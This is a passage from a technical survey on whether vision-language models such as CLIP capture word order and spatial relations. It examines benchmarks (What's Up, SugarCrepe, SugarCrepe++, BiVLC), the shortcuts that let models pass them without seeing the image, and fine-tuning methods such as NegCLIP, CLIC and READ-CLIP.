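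The experiment supports the claim about retrieval, at least for most of the performance on COCO and Flickr30k. The claim about contrastive training is true by construction, as the three-photo batch in the first section illustrates. The rest of the argument goes beyond what the experiment measured. It used finished models and did not compare the training loss on CLIP's web data with and without word order. Recall@1 is also a cruder measure than the loss. A model that already ranks the right caption first can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, and word order might help with that. If part of CLIP's 16-point drop on COCO reflects lost information about order, the incentive to learn order is weak but not zero.

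Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Tejankar and colleagues trained contrastive models on bags of words instead of captions and found no significant harm to image classification. Like the bag-of-words result from CLIP's development, this finding concerns object recognition, and it doesn't show that a model trained with word order intact will ignore it.

The claim that the lack of incentive *caused* the failure is the most speculative part, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Testing it requires changing the training so that order matters, as they did with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions with swapped words. BLIP did badly on the order tests even though its training already included mismatched image-caption pairs chosen for their similarity to the correct ones. That is compatible with the hypothesis, because two similar photographs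 seldom have captions made of the same words. Theorists have since formalized the argument.

### What's Up: the same objects in four positions

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, avoided ARO's absurd captions by taking their own photographs. For example, they photographed a mug on a table, under it, to its left and to its right, using a tripod and changing as little else as possible. The benchmark has 205 such sets of four, or 820 photographs. About half show an object and a piece of furniture. The rest show two objects on a black tabletop, with "in front of" and "behind" replacing "on" and "under". For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Each preposition is right equally often, so a model that can't see the image gets 25%.

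A model that treats captions as bags of words could pass What's Up if it linked "under" to pictures with one thing beneath another, so the benchmark doesn't test word order. A model that fails represents the relation itself poorly, either in how it encodes the preposition or in how it encodes the picture.

All 18 models in the study did badly. CLIP scored 31.0% and a larger version of CLIP scored 26.1%. The best model, a BLIP fine-tuned to answer questions about images, scored 47.8%, while people got all 100 examples in a sample right. Kamath and colleagues also counted how often a model was right on both photographs of an opposite pair, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it. CLIP got 0.5% of the furniture pairs and 1.0% of the tabletop pairs right, compared with 6.3% for guessing. No model got more than 2.9% of the complete sets of four right in either the furniture or the tabletop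 photographs.

Scores below chance on pairs suggest that CLIP gives the same answer whatever the picture shows, and Delisle and Perona confirmed this by giving it only the two opposite captions:

| Caption pair | Accuracy when the first is true | Accuracy when the second is true |
|---|---|---|
| on / under | 92.2% | 22.3% |
| left of / right of | 90.7% | 11.2% |
| in front of / behind | 80.4% | 10.8% |

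CLIP nearly always chooses the same preposition within each pair, which gives an average of 51.2% over all six, about the same as random guessing. A similar bias could also produce an average near 50% on ARO's left-right cases.

To find out why, Kamath and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-2B, a web dataset used to train open versions of CLIP. Only about 0.2% contain one of the spatial prepositions they looked for, and "to the left of" occurs in about five captions per million. Many of those are ambiguous, because "left" can mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the photograph. Kamath and colleagues also make a version of the shortcut argument, that the model has little need to learn prepositions during training. It has to learn what a Bernese mountain dog looks like because a batch of 32,000 captions will contain several breeds of dog, but a batch will almost never contain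 the same scene twice with a different preposition.

One experiment by Kamath and colleagues supports the idea that rarity matters. "Background" appears in 0.84% of LAION captions, far more often than "behind". Two CLIP models trained on LAION had to decide which of two objects was behind the other. They averaged 52% with captions of the form "A behind B" and 67% with "B with A in the background", where chance is 50%. The models had some information about depth, and the more common wording helped them use it. The researchers found no other word that worked this way.

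Their attempts at retraining are harder to reconcile with the shortcut hypothesis. Fine-tuning CLIP on 4 million LAION captions that contain prepositions raised its What's Up score only from 31.0% to 33.1%. They then added a wrong caption for each image with the preposition reversed, so that the model could no longer do well while ignoring the preposition. CLIP failed to fit this training data. It learned to narrow the batch down to the right caption and its reversed version but not to choose between them, and its What's Up score fell to 29.3%. If the missing incentive were the whole explanation, supplying it should have helped. The ambiguous captions may be partly responsible, since a model can't learn a consistent meaning of "left" from captions that use the word inconsistently. Fine-tuning may also have come too late, or CLIP's design may make these relations hard to learn.

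Researchers still use both benchmarks to evaluate new training methods, as in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026). But What's Up is now too easy for the best multimodal language models. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports 99.5% for GPT-5 and 99.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 72.8% for the older GPT-4o. In each half of the benchmark, GPT-5 answered all four items correctly in at least 98% of the sets, which it could not have done by favouring one preposition. Weaker models remain less reliable. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), average accuracy on the "on" and "under" photographs fell as the number of answer options grew from two to four, although Qwen3-VL-8B stayed near the maximum.

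Dual encoders have not made the same progress. Delisle and Perona tested 14 of them on the What's Up benchmark, using Winoground's group score. All 14 scored between 0.5% and 5.4%, below the 16.7% expected by chance. The three versions of SigLIP-2, the successor to SigLIP, scored between 2.1% and 4.2%.

A general failure of image encoders to capture the layout of a scene probably doesn't explain the difference. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) combined What's Up photographs into scenes with three objects in a row and examined the features that the image encoders of several multimodal language models passed on. A linear classifier could read each object's position from those features almost perfectly. But these encoders pass on a separate vector for each small region of the image, whereas CLIP has to fit the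 whole scene into one vector.

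## SugarCrepe: when a model that never sees the image passes the test

Many of ARO's wrong captions are so odd that a reader could reject them without the picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, measured how far that alone would get a model. They gave two blind models the captions from ARO and two similar benchmarks, CREPE and VL-CheckList. One of the models, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other rates its grammar. Each chose the caption it rated highest. Hsieh and colleagues compared them with 17 versions of CLIP, which did receive the images. Six of the ten tasks are shown here, with accuracy in percent:

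| | Plausibility model | Grammar model | Best of 17 CLIP models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO relations | 61.7 | 59.6 | 53.9 | 50 |
| ARO attributes | 82.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 50 |
| ARO COCO order | 59.8 | 74.3 | 44.9 | 20 |
| ARO Flickr30k order | 63.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 | 20 |
| CREPE swaps | 70.8 | 50.9 | 32.7 | 16.7 |
| VL-CheckList objects | 82.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 | 50 |

On nine of the ten tasks, the better of the two blind models beat every version of CLIP. The exception was VL-CheckList's object test, where the wrong caption names a different object. The plausibility model also did well there, but CLIP is good at recognising objects, and its best version scored higher. All three benchmarks make their wrong captions with simple rules, which produce phrases such as "Empty zebras" and "There is a words".

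CLIP had the picture as well as the odd wording to go on, so its low scores still count against it.

### How SugarCrepe removes the odd captions

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe from COCO images and captions in three steps. First, they had ChatGPT alter each true caption so that it described a different scene but stayed fluent and sensible. Before making a swap, ChatGPT had to state whether any swap would give a sensible sentence. One example in its instructions changes "A girl in a pink shirt holding a blue umbrella" to "A girl in a blue shirt holding a pink umbrella", which is no less plausible than the original.

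Second, people checked the new captions against the images and removed any that were still true. If a picture shows a man and a child on a sofa, changing "child" to "girl" may leave the caption true.

The third step, adversarial refinement, discards items until the two blind models do no better than chance. For each item, Hsieh and colleagues subtract the wrong caption's plausibility score from the right caption's, then do the same with the grammar scores. A positive gap means the blind model would choose correctly. The two gaps place each item in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The researchers divide this square into 100 × 100 cells and pair each cell with the one opposite it through the centre, where both gaps have the opposite sign. They keep every item in the emptier cell of each pair and an equally large random sample from the fuller one.

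Here are seven made-up items on a coarser grid, with cells 0.5 wide:

| Item | Plausibility gap | Grammar gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | One of A, B and C stays |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | One of A, B and C stays |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | One of A, B and C stays |
| D | −0.6 | −0.4 | Stays |
| E | 0.3 | −0.2 | Stays |
| F | −0.1 | 0.4 | Stays |
| G | 0.2 | 0.7 | Goes |

A, B and C share a cell, and D is alone in the opposite one, so D stays and only one of the three can stay with it. E and F are in opposite cells, so both stay. G is removed because nothing is in the cell opposite it. Each blind model was right on five of the original seven items and is right on two of the remaining four. Combining the two scores doesn't help, because a rule that picks the right caption in one cell picks the wrong caption in the opposite cell.

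Both models score between 49% and 50% on the finished benchmark. The procedure guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence of how other blind models would do.

### Results for each type of wrong caption

SugarCrepe has 7,512 items, each with one image, one true caption and one wrong caption, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The CLIP column shows the accuracy of a small, widely tested version of CLIP.

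| Type | Items | Example of the change | CLIP | Best of 17 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 1,652 | bears become ducks | 90.9 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Replace attribute | 788 | a blue bike becomes red | 80.1 | 88.1 | 99 |
| Replace relation | 1,406 | a man sitting at a laptop now stands | 69.2 | 74.8 | 97 |
| Swap objects | 246 | a cat on a laptop next to a person is now on the person | 61.4 | 67.5 | 99 |
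| Swap attributes | 666 | the shirt and umbrella exchange colours | 64.0 | 74.9 | 100 |
| Add object | 2,062 | a robot toy joins the teddy bear | 77.2 | 93.1 | 99 |
| Add attribute | 692 | three people become three elderly people | 68.8 | 86.1 | 99 |

Only the 912 swaps test structure. A model can reject the other wrong captions by detecting a word that doesn't fit the image, such as "ducks" or "robot". In principle, a bag-of-words model that recognised every concept could get all 6,600 of those items right, guess on the swaps and score 94% overall. CLIP scores 76.6% averaged over items, or 72.9% averaged over types, and neither figure is much evidence about word order. Replaced relations are the hardest of the replacements, but like What's Up they test whether a model recognises a relation, not whether it can tell which thing fills which role.

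Larger models and more data helped less with swaps than with additions. One version of CLIP had 17 times as many parameters as another and was trained on five times as many image-caption pairs. It scored 15 points higher than the smaller version on added objects and 11 points higher on swapped attributes, but only 0.8 points higher on swapped objects (62.2% against 61.4%).

### Language priors

A model's language prior is its preference for some sentences over others regardless of the image. In *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that an ordinary language model's prior is enough to pass most of ARO. They had GPT-2 pick the caption with the lowest perplexity. The smallest GPT-2, which is no larger than CLIP, got 95% on COCO order, 85% on relations and 77% on attributes.

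This doesn't show that CLIP was using the same cue, so Wu and colleagues averaged the perplexities from three larger language models and selected the attribute cases, about 15% of the total, where the wrong caption had the lower average perplexity. A model that relied on plausibility would do badly on these. CLIP's accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 57.9%, and that of BLIP's matching head from 88.6% to 88.1%, so neither score depended much on plausibility. However, a version of CLIP retrained on swapped captions lost 13 points.

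CLIP's 57.9% over about 4,000 such cases is too far above 50% to be luck, so CLIP seems to get a little information about binding from the picture. BLIP gets much more. It usually matched adjectives to the right nouns even when the wrong match was more plausible, which a bag-of-words model could not do.

The prior matters more for models that score a caption by how likely they would be to write it. BLIP can also generate captions, and Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, used the probability of a caption given the image as its score. By Bayes' rule,

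P(caption | image) = P(image | caption) × P(caption) / P(image).

P(image) is the same for every candidate caption. The score therefore combines how well the caption fits the picture with P(caption), which is how common such a caption is. Lin and colleagues remove some or all of the second part by using

P(caption | image) / P(caption)^α,

where α = 0 leaves the prior in and α = 1 divides it out completely. They estimate P(caption) by giving BLIP images of random noise.

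Suppose a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen. To use made-up numbers, BLIP might give "people are cooking in a kitchen" a probability of 0.004 and "people are posing in a kitchen" 0.003, because people cook in kitchens more often than they pose in them. If BLIP gives the same captions probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005 with the noise images, dividing the first pair by the second changes the scores to 2 and 6, so the correct caption scores higher.

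On ARO, BLIP with noise images scored 98.6% on COCO order and 87.6% on relations. The real pictures raised those scores by less than two points. On SugarCrepe the pictures made much more difference:

| | Replace | Swap | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images only | 75.9 | 77.1 | 70.9 |
| Real images, prior left in (α = 0) | 93.3 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Real images, prior divided out (α = 1) | 83.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 |

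After the division, BLIP still gets 85.5% of swaps right, which suggests that it uses the image to work out which thing has which role or attribute. But the estimate of the prior is rough, so some of its effect may remain. The first row is a problem for SugarCrepe, because adversarial refinement was supposed to keep blind models near 50%.

### Blind models that pass SugarCrepe

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks and found the same problem in many of them. They trained a small captioning model on web data, fine-tuned it on COCO and tested it without images. It averaged 82.4% over SugarCrepe's seven types, compared with 72.9% for CLIP. It also beat CLIP on swaps, with 74.4% on objects and 78.4% on attributes. CLIP did better only on replaced objects and attributes.

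Caption length was one of several cues available to the blind model. Adding an object or attribute makes a caption longer, and a longer sentence usually has a lower total probability. LLaMA-2, a language model, got 92% to 94% of the additions right using total probability. When Udandarao and colleagues divided the log-probability by the caption's length, accuracy fell to 52% for added attributes and 16% for added objects.

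Writing style is another cue, since people wrote all the true captions and ChatGPT wrote all the false ones. In *BIVLC*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on top of CLIP's text encoder to tell human captions from machine-written ones. Choosing the caption the classifier rated more likely to be human gave 74.6% accuracy on SugarCrepe, almost as good as CLIP's 76.6%.

Adversarial refinement missed these cues because it balances only the scores of the two models it uses. Udandarao and colleagues tried two models closely related to the grammar model but trained to recognise paraphrases instead of grammatical errors. These models averaged 68%, and Flan-T5, a larger language model, averaged 79.5%.

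CLIP's scores of 61% and 64% on swaps are low, and a model that never sees the image scores higher, at 74% and 78%. Scoring above 50% doesn't show that CLIP represents any structure, because a slight preference for the human-written caption could explain the margin.

### Adding a reworded caption

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) adds a reworded caption that is still true of the image, called a hard positive, to 4,757 of the replace and swap items. One image has the true captions "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", while the wrong caption describes them as "far from the water". A model passes an item if it scores both true captions higher than the wrong one. Random scores would pass a third of the time.

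CLIP passed 45% of the items for each kind of swap, while people passed 97% to 100%. Some models that had outscored CLIP now scored below it. ALBEF, a joint model, had beaten CLIP by 63% to 59% on SugarCrepe's object swaps, but here it passed only 29%, about what guessing would give. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that models trained on specially made wrong captions also do substantially worse on SugarCrepe++.

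Dumpala and colleagues also compared the captions with each other, without the image. The two true captions should be closer to each other than either is to the wrong one. In CLIP's text encoder, this held for only 20% of object swaps, where chance is again one third. Swapping two nouns usually changed the caption's vector less than rewording the sentence did, much as Denning and colleagues found in text-only language models.

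SugarCrepe++ doesn't rule out success without the image either. Given only the three captions, people identified the wrong one in 93% to 97% of the swap items, because the other two mean the same thing. A dual encoder can't compare the captions this way, since it scores each one separately, but a multimodal language model could if the prompt listed all three.

### Adding a second picture

Miranda and colleagues used Winoground's design of two pictures and two captions. They used an image generator to make four pictures for each of SugarCrepe's wrong captions, and annotators picked the best one or rejected all four. In a second round, annotators removed items whose new picture also fitted the original caption. These steps removed 61% of the items, and the remaining 2,933 make up BiVLC. The table gives text, image and group scores.

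| | Replace | Swap | Add | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.1 / 60.4 / 57.3 | 46.5 / 16.2 / 13.7 | 70.3 / 44.6 / 39.6 | 75.8 / 52.4 / 49.1 |
| Open CapPa | 70.3 / 62.8 / 53.0 | 41.0 / 30.6 / 20.6 | 14.7 / 46.3 / 9.3 | 57.7 / 56.2 / 42.0 |
| VQAScore-XXL | 89.9 / 88.3 / 83.9 | 72.1 / 66.3 / 56.8 | 80.4 / 65.5 / 58.7 | 86.2 / 81.9 / 76.5 |
| Chance | 25 / 25 / 16.7 | 25 / 25 / 16.7 | 25 / 25 / 16.7 | 25 / 25 / 16.7 |

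People had a group score of 86.8% on a sample of all types. CLIP does well on replacements, but its group score on swaps is no better than guessing. CLIP therefore recognises most of the objects and attributes in these pictures but usually can't tell how they are arranged.

Open CapPa's results show how misleading SugarCrepe can be. The model scores a caption by how likely it would be to generate that caption, and it got 90.6% on SugarCrepe, more than any of the dual encoders that Miranda and colleagues took from earlier work. On BiVLC, it had the lowest group score of all the existing models they tested. Its text score on additions was only 14.7%, probably because it gives the shorter caption a higher score for both pictures. VQAScore-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that scores a caption by whether the answer to "does the image show this?" is yes, did well on both benchmarks.

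BiVLC also has a cue that models can exploit. Its original pictures are photographs with human captions, while the added pictures and their captions are machine-made. A detector that only matched human with human and machine with machine got a text score of 66.7%. CLIP's 46.5% text score on swaps may partly reflect this cue. The group score is much harder to inflate this way, since the detector got only 19.6% on it.

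CLIP also seems to favour the generated pictures. Given a machine-written caption, it chose the matching generated picture 83% of the time, but given a human caption, it chose the matching photograph only 69% of the time. This lowers CLIP's image score for reasons unrelated to word order. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), one of several later attempts to correct the imbalance, also found that the models it started from, including SigLIP 2, were worse at choosing images than at choosing captions.

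### What a sound test has to control

Filtering out captions that one language model scores as odd can still leave cues that another model can detect. Adding a second picture that fits the other caption, as in Winoground and BiVLC, works against any model that doesn't see the images. The captions should also come from a single source, as Udandarao and colleagues recommend, and so should the pictures. To test structure, both captions need to use the same words, and a separate check should confirm that the model recognises the things they mention. Winoground meets most of these conditions, but it is small and many of its items require other skills.

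The finding about CLIP still holds under these stricter conditions. Its group score is at or below chance on Winoground and on BiVLC's swaps, and shortcuts that ignore the image can't explain a low score. The evidence for the broader claim that vision-language models behave like bags of words is weaker. BLIP binds attributes even when the wrong caption is more plausible, and VQAScore-XXL scores 56.8% on BiVLC's swaps, more than three times chance.

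SugarCrepe is no longer very informative about the best current models. Gandhi and colleagues report that four recent multimodal language models score 91% to 95% on it, about what a perfect bag of words could get. They also built a new test on which three text-only models score between 48% and 50%. On its single-element captions, such as "There is a sofa in the image", CLIP scored 69.5%, SigLIP 2 scored 74.2% and the multimodal language models scored 86% to 90%. The newer models' advantage in recognition therefore doesn't depend on the cues that those three text-only models can detect. But the test contains only replacements, so it gives no direct evidence about word order.

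SugarCrepe scores also depend on how researchers pose the question. In *MLLMCLIP*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) listed both captions in a prompt and asked multimodal language models to choose. LLaVA-1.6 was right 95.6% of the time when the true caption came first and 74.3% when it came second. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 94% to 95% in either order, but a version fine-tuned to turn images and captions into separate vectors scored 83.0%. Kim and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning weakens compositional understanding. That may be right, but the original model could also have scored higher because the prompt let it compare the two captions and reject the less plausible one, which the fine-tuned version couldn't do. The Winoground group scores above 60% for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking are better evidence that such models use word order, because choosing the more plausible caption would not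 have helped on that test.

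## NegCLIP and its successors: training on captions with swapped words

If CLIP ignores word order because its training batches rarely require it, adding captions that do require it should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned for five passes through COCO on a single consumer graphics card.

### How the training works

A program parses each caption and swaps two of its nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or longer noun phrases. For example, "a horse eats grass and a zebra drinks water" may become "a zebra eats grass and a horse drinks water". In each pass through the data, training uses one of these altered captions per original caption as a negative example, or swap negative. A batch of N images therefore has N true captions and N swap negatives, and the model computes an N × 2N matrix of image-caption similarities.

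Here is a batch of two images, with made-up similarities for a text encoder that ignores word order:

| | "the horse is eating the grass" | "a red bus behind a blue car" | "the grass is eating the horse" | "a blue bus behind a red car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the horse | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The loss for each row is computed as in the three-photo batch in the first section, except that the wrong captions now include the swap negatives. With the same factor of 10, the loss for the horse photo is 0.82, and it falls to 0.49 if the reversed caption's similarity to the photo drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Each of the two true captions also has a column loss, based on the probability of the right photo. The swap negatives have no column loss because no photo in the batch matches them.

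Yuksekgonul and colleagues also made the images in each batch harder to tell apart. For each image, they used CLIP to find the three most similar images in COCO, and added one of them to the batch with its own true and swapped captions. If both images show a horse, for example, the word "horse" alone doesn't identify which one a caption describes.

The text encoder can lower this loss by learning which caption fits the picture, as intended. But because no swapped caption ever matches a picture during training, it can also lower the loss by learning to give strange-sounding captions a low score with every picture. This would work well on ARO, where many of the wrong captions are strange.

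### The gains, and a control without hard negatives

The control in this table is a copy of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO without the hard negatives. The last column is Recall@1 for finding the caption that belongs to an image. All figures are percentages.

| | Relations | Attributes | COCO order | Flickr30k order | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59 | 62 | 46 | 59 | 50 |
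| Control | 63 | 65 | 36 | 50 | 59 |
| NegCLIP | 81 | 71 | 86 | 91 | 56 |

The paper's text gives the gain on relations as 63% to 81%, but in this table 63% is the control's score and plain CLIP scores 59%. The hard negatives account for 18 of the 22 points gained over plain CLIP on relations, and for 6 of the 9 gained on attributes.

The control, which had ordinary contrastive training on COCO, got worse at the order tests. Its retrieval improved by nine points, but its accuracy on COCO order fell by ten. This is better evidence for the shortcut hypothesis than the experiment with shuffled captions, because the model became less sensitive to word order while improving at the task it was trained on. The control doesn't show how much of NegCLIP's gain comes from the swapped captions and how much from the similar images.

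### The smaller gain on SugarCrepe

Hsieh and colleagues checked whether NegCLIP had learned to spot strange captions. They took COCO captions, the same source that SugarCrepe uses, and made wrong captions from them with the rules of the older benchmarks. The model had two captions to choose from in both tests, so the main difference was the quality of the wrong captions. These are the results for swaps:

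| | Rule-made swaps | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned without negatives | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| Humans | 100 | 99.5 |

NegCLIP's advantage over the control shrinks from 25.5 points to 4.5. Hsieh and colleagues also trained models from scratch on COCO, and training on swapped captions raised scores by 32 points on the rule-made swaps and 8 on SugarCrepe's.

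They conclude that the models overfit to flaws in the wrong captions, and two of their other results support this. They trained one version on captions with a replaced word and no swaps, and it still got 90% of the rule-made swaps right. They trained another on captions with an added "no" or "not". It recognised 99.5% of such captions as wrong, compared with 61% for the control, but did no better than the control on SugarCrepe. It had probably learned to reject any caption containing a negation.

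The hard negatives account for only part of NegCLIP's 12-point lead over plain CLIP on SugarCrepe's swaps. The control gained 7.6 points over plain CLIP, although its training did little to reward learning word order and it had become slightly worse at rule-made swaps. SugarCrepe's true captions come from COCO, so familiarity with their style may have helped. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, warn about this overlap for several retrained models.

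Peleg and colleagues also ran these models on Winoground, where recognising a strange caption doesn't help. NegCLIP scored 30.2% on text, 11.0% on image and 8.0% on group, compared with 31.2%, 11.0% and 8.7% for plain CLIP. None of the seven earlier retrained models they tested beat plain CLIP's group score.

The lack of progress on the image score is understandable, because NegCLIP never trains on pairs of pictures that show the same things in reversed roles. TripletCLIP, a later method, generates a picture for each wrong caption, but its image score is only 11.2%, possibly because most of its wrong captions change what is in the scene instead of rearranging it. The text score is harder to explain, since NegCLIP was trained to pick the right caption from two with the same words. Many Winoground items require other skills, but CLIP scored about the same on those that don't.

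### True captions that the retrained models reject

A model that has learned to penalise altered captions should also penalise alterations that leave the caption true. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this by adding a hard positive to each of about 56,000 existing test items:

| | Original caption | Hard negative | Hard positive |
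|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | "cutting board next to pan" | "cutting board far from pan" | "cutting board near pan" |
| Swap | "the crouched cat and the open door" | "the open cat and the crouched door" | "the open door and the crouched cat" |

The swap items suit the question well because all three captions contain the same words, and the hard positive reorders them without changing which adjective goes with which noun. As on SugarCrepe++, a model passes an item only if it scores both true captions above the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues also measured brittleness, the share of items where one true caption scores above the wrong caption and the other scores below it.

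The table lists, in order, accuracy without the hard positive, accuracy with it, and brittleness. DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on detailed machine-written captions and on captions made wrong by replacing a word. Kamath and colleagues trained the two versions below it themselves.

| | Replacements | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 / 46.8 / 23.2 | 60.5 / 49.6 / 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 / 52.1 / 21.5 | 70.9 / 56.7 / 26.4 |
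| DAC-LLM | 87.6 / 48.9 / 40.1 | 72.0 / 61.1 / 21.6 |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 / 55.7 / 21.0 | 74.3 / 60.5 / 25.1 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 / 58.0 / 16.9 | 73.2 / 61.1 / 22.9 |
| Chance | 50 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 50 / 33.3 / 33.3 |

DAC-LLM shows the problem most clearly. On replacements, it beats CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by only 2 when the test includes the hard positive. Its average score is 0.160 for the original caption, 0.134 for the wrong one and 0.131 for the true rewording, so a harmless synonym lowers the score slightly more than an error does. CLIP's average for the original captions is much higher, at 0.234. This matters because some people use these scores to filter web data or judge generated images.

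Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every altered caption is wrong, so the model only needs to detect that a caption has been altered. They say that brittleness rises after such training in almost all cases, but in their table it rises in 10 of 14 comparisons, which cover seven published models on both kinds of item.

NegCLIP is more brittle than CLIP on swaps, but with the hard positive included, its pass rate is still 7 points higher than CLIP's on swaps and 5 points higher on replacements. So it did learn something about which adjective goes with which noun, unless it is only giving low scores to unlikely phrases such as "open cat". The replacement results also depend on a small vocabulary. Kamath and colleagues wrote fixed substitutes for only 14 relations and 24 attributes, including "chestnut" for "brown", and a model may give "chestnut grass" a low score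 because the phrase was rare in its training data.

They tried to fix this by adding hard positives to the training data. They used the language model LLaMA-2 to reword each of 591,753 COCO captions without changing its meaning, then trained CLIP on the original, wrong and reworded versions of each caption. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this reduced brittleness by 4 points on replacements and 2 on swaps. Accuracy with the hard positive rose by 2.3 points on replacements but only 0.6 on swaps. On the usual test for replacements, accuracy fell by 5 points, perhaps because the model could no longer treat every alteration as an error.

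The model needed both hard positives and hard negatives. With hard positives alone, it passed only 51% of the swaps, since it could treat every alteration as harmless. Training also carried over only partly from one kind of alteration to another. A version trained only on replacements passed 56% of the swaps, compared with 62% for one trained only on swaps.

Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025) found the same split between the two kinds of test in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, which compared retrained models on SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++. CE-CLIP, which adds two loss terms to make more use of the hard negatives, scored 13 points above plain CLIP on SugarCrepe but 4 points below it on SugarCrepe++. NegCLIP beat plain CLIP on both.

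### Later methods: more true captions, reconstruction and masking

Peleg and colleagues' method, CLIC, joins two random images side by side and joins their captions. To make the wrong caption, it swaps a word from one half with a word from the other, choosing words of the same grammatical type where it can. With "a red bus in the rain" and "two bowls of soup", it might swap "bus" and "soup". Because any image can be paired with any other, this produces highly varied swap negatives without a language model, though many of them will sound odd.

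Each joined image also has four true captions. The first consists of the first sentence from each original caption, the second has the same two sentences in reverse order, and the last two use other sentences from the original captions. CLIC trains the text encoder to score all four above the wrong caption and to give the first two nearly the same vector. Every second training step uses ordinary single images, so that the model doesn't adapt too much to joined ones. The image encoder stays unchanged.

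When Peleg and colleagues added these parts one at a time, joined images with one true and one wrong caption improved results on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. The extra true captions and the matching of reordered sentences produced the gains on SugarCrepe++. This fits the diagnosis by Kamath and colleagues, but CLIC's true captions are often loose descriptions of the scene, which Kamath and colleagues had found to be of little use. They compared versions of the SVLC method with and without paraphrases, and wrote that the paraphrases made the model significantly more oversensitive. Their figures are mixed. With paraphrases, brittleness fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements but rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps. Accuracy with the hard positive barely changed on replacements and fell by 16 points on swaps. CLIC may do better because each of its true captions competes directly with the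 same wrong one.

The best small version of CLIC scores 61.5% on SugarCrepe++'s swaps, compared with 45.7% for CLIP. Its group score on Winoground is 10.7%, compared with CLIP's 8.7%, a difference of eight items. Applying CLIC to CLIPS, a larger and more recent dual encoder, raises the Winoground group score from 12.5% to 15.2%, which is still below chance.

READ-CLIP, a method by Kwon and colleagues, keeps the hard negatives and adds two training tasks for the text encoder. In the first, a language model with fixed weights receives only the caption's vector and has to produce a different caption of the same image. Kamath, Hessel and Chang had already used a similar reconstruction task to measure what CLIP's text vectors leave out. If the vector for "a cat chasing a dog" records only a cat, a dog and a chase, the language model has to guess which animal is chasing. For ordinary scenes it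 can often guess correctly from plausibility, so the task does little to make the encoder record roles. Using a different caption as the target keeps the encoder from simply memorising the wording. The second task pulls the vectors of a caption and its paraphrase together, and pushes the caption's vector away from those of other captions' paraphrases in the batch.

READ-CLIP scored almost 10 points higher than CLIP on SugarCrepe++ and about 5 points higher than NegCLIP. On a version of What's Up where guessing gives about 42%, it scored 43.9%, so it learned little about spatial relations from either of its training tasks.

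MACCO, the method in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, needs no swapped captions. It uses a parser to find the phrases that express attributes and relations, hides them, and trains the model to fill in the missing words using the rest of the caption and the whole image. In a parallel task, the model reconstructs hidden regions of the image using the whole caption. Both tasks adjust only the text side of the model.

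MACCO raised accuracy on ARO's order tests from 54% to 76%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 49%. A text encoder can therefore become more sensitive to word order without training on reordered captions, probably because the surrounding words help it predict a missing word. But predicting "eating" between "horse" and "grass" doesn't require representing who is eating whom. On the swaps with hard positives, MACCO passed 53.8%, compared with 49.7% for CLIP.

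*Causal Graphical Models for Vision-Language Compositional Understanding* (Parascandolo, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) keeps CLIP's image encoder unchanged but replaces the comparison of image and caption vectors with a trained decoder, which scores a caption by the probability of its words. An ordinary captioning model predicts words from left to right, so in "a brown bird" it has to predict "brown" before "bird". This decoder follows the sentence's syntactic tree and predicts "bird" first, then "brown" given "bird" and the image. This builds syntactic relations directly into the score, but because the score is a caption probability, it also includes the language prior that inflated BLIP's results on ARO. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the encoders unchanged and trains a small network to match words with parts of the image.

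### Recognising a part alone and in a full caption

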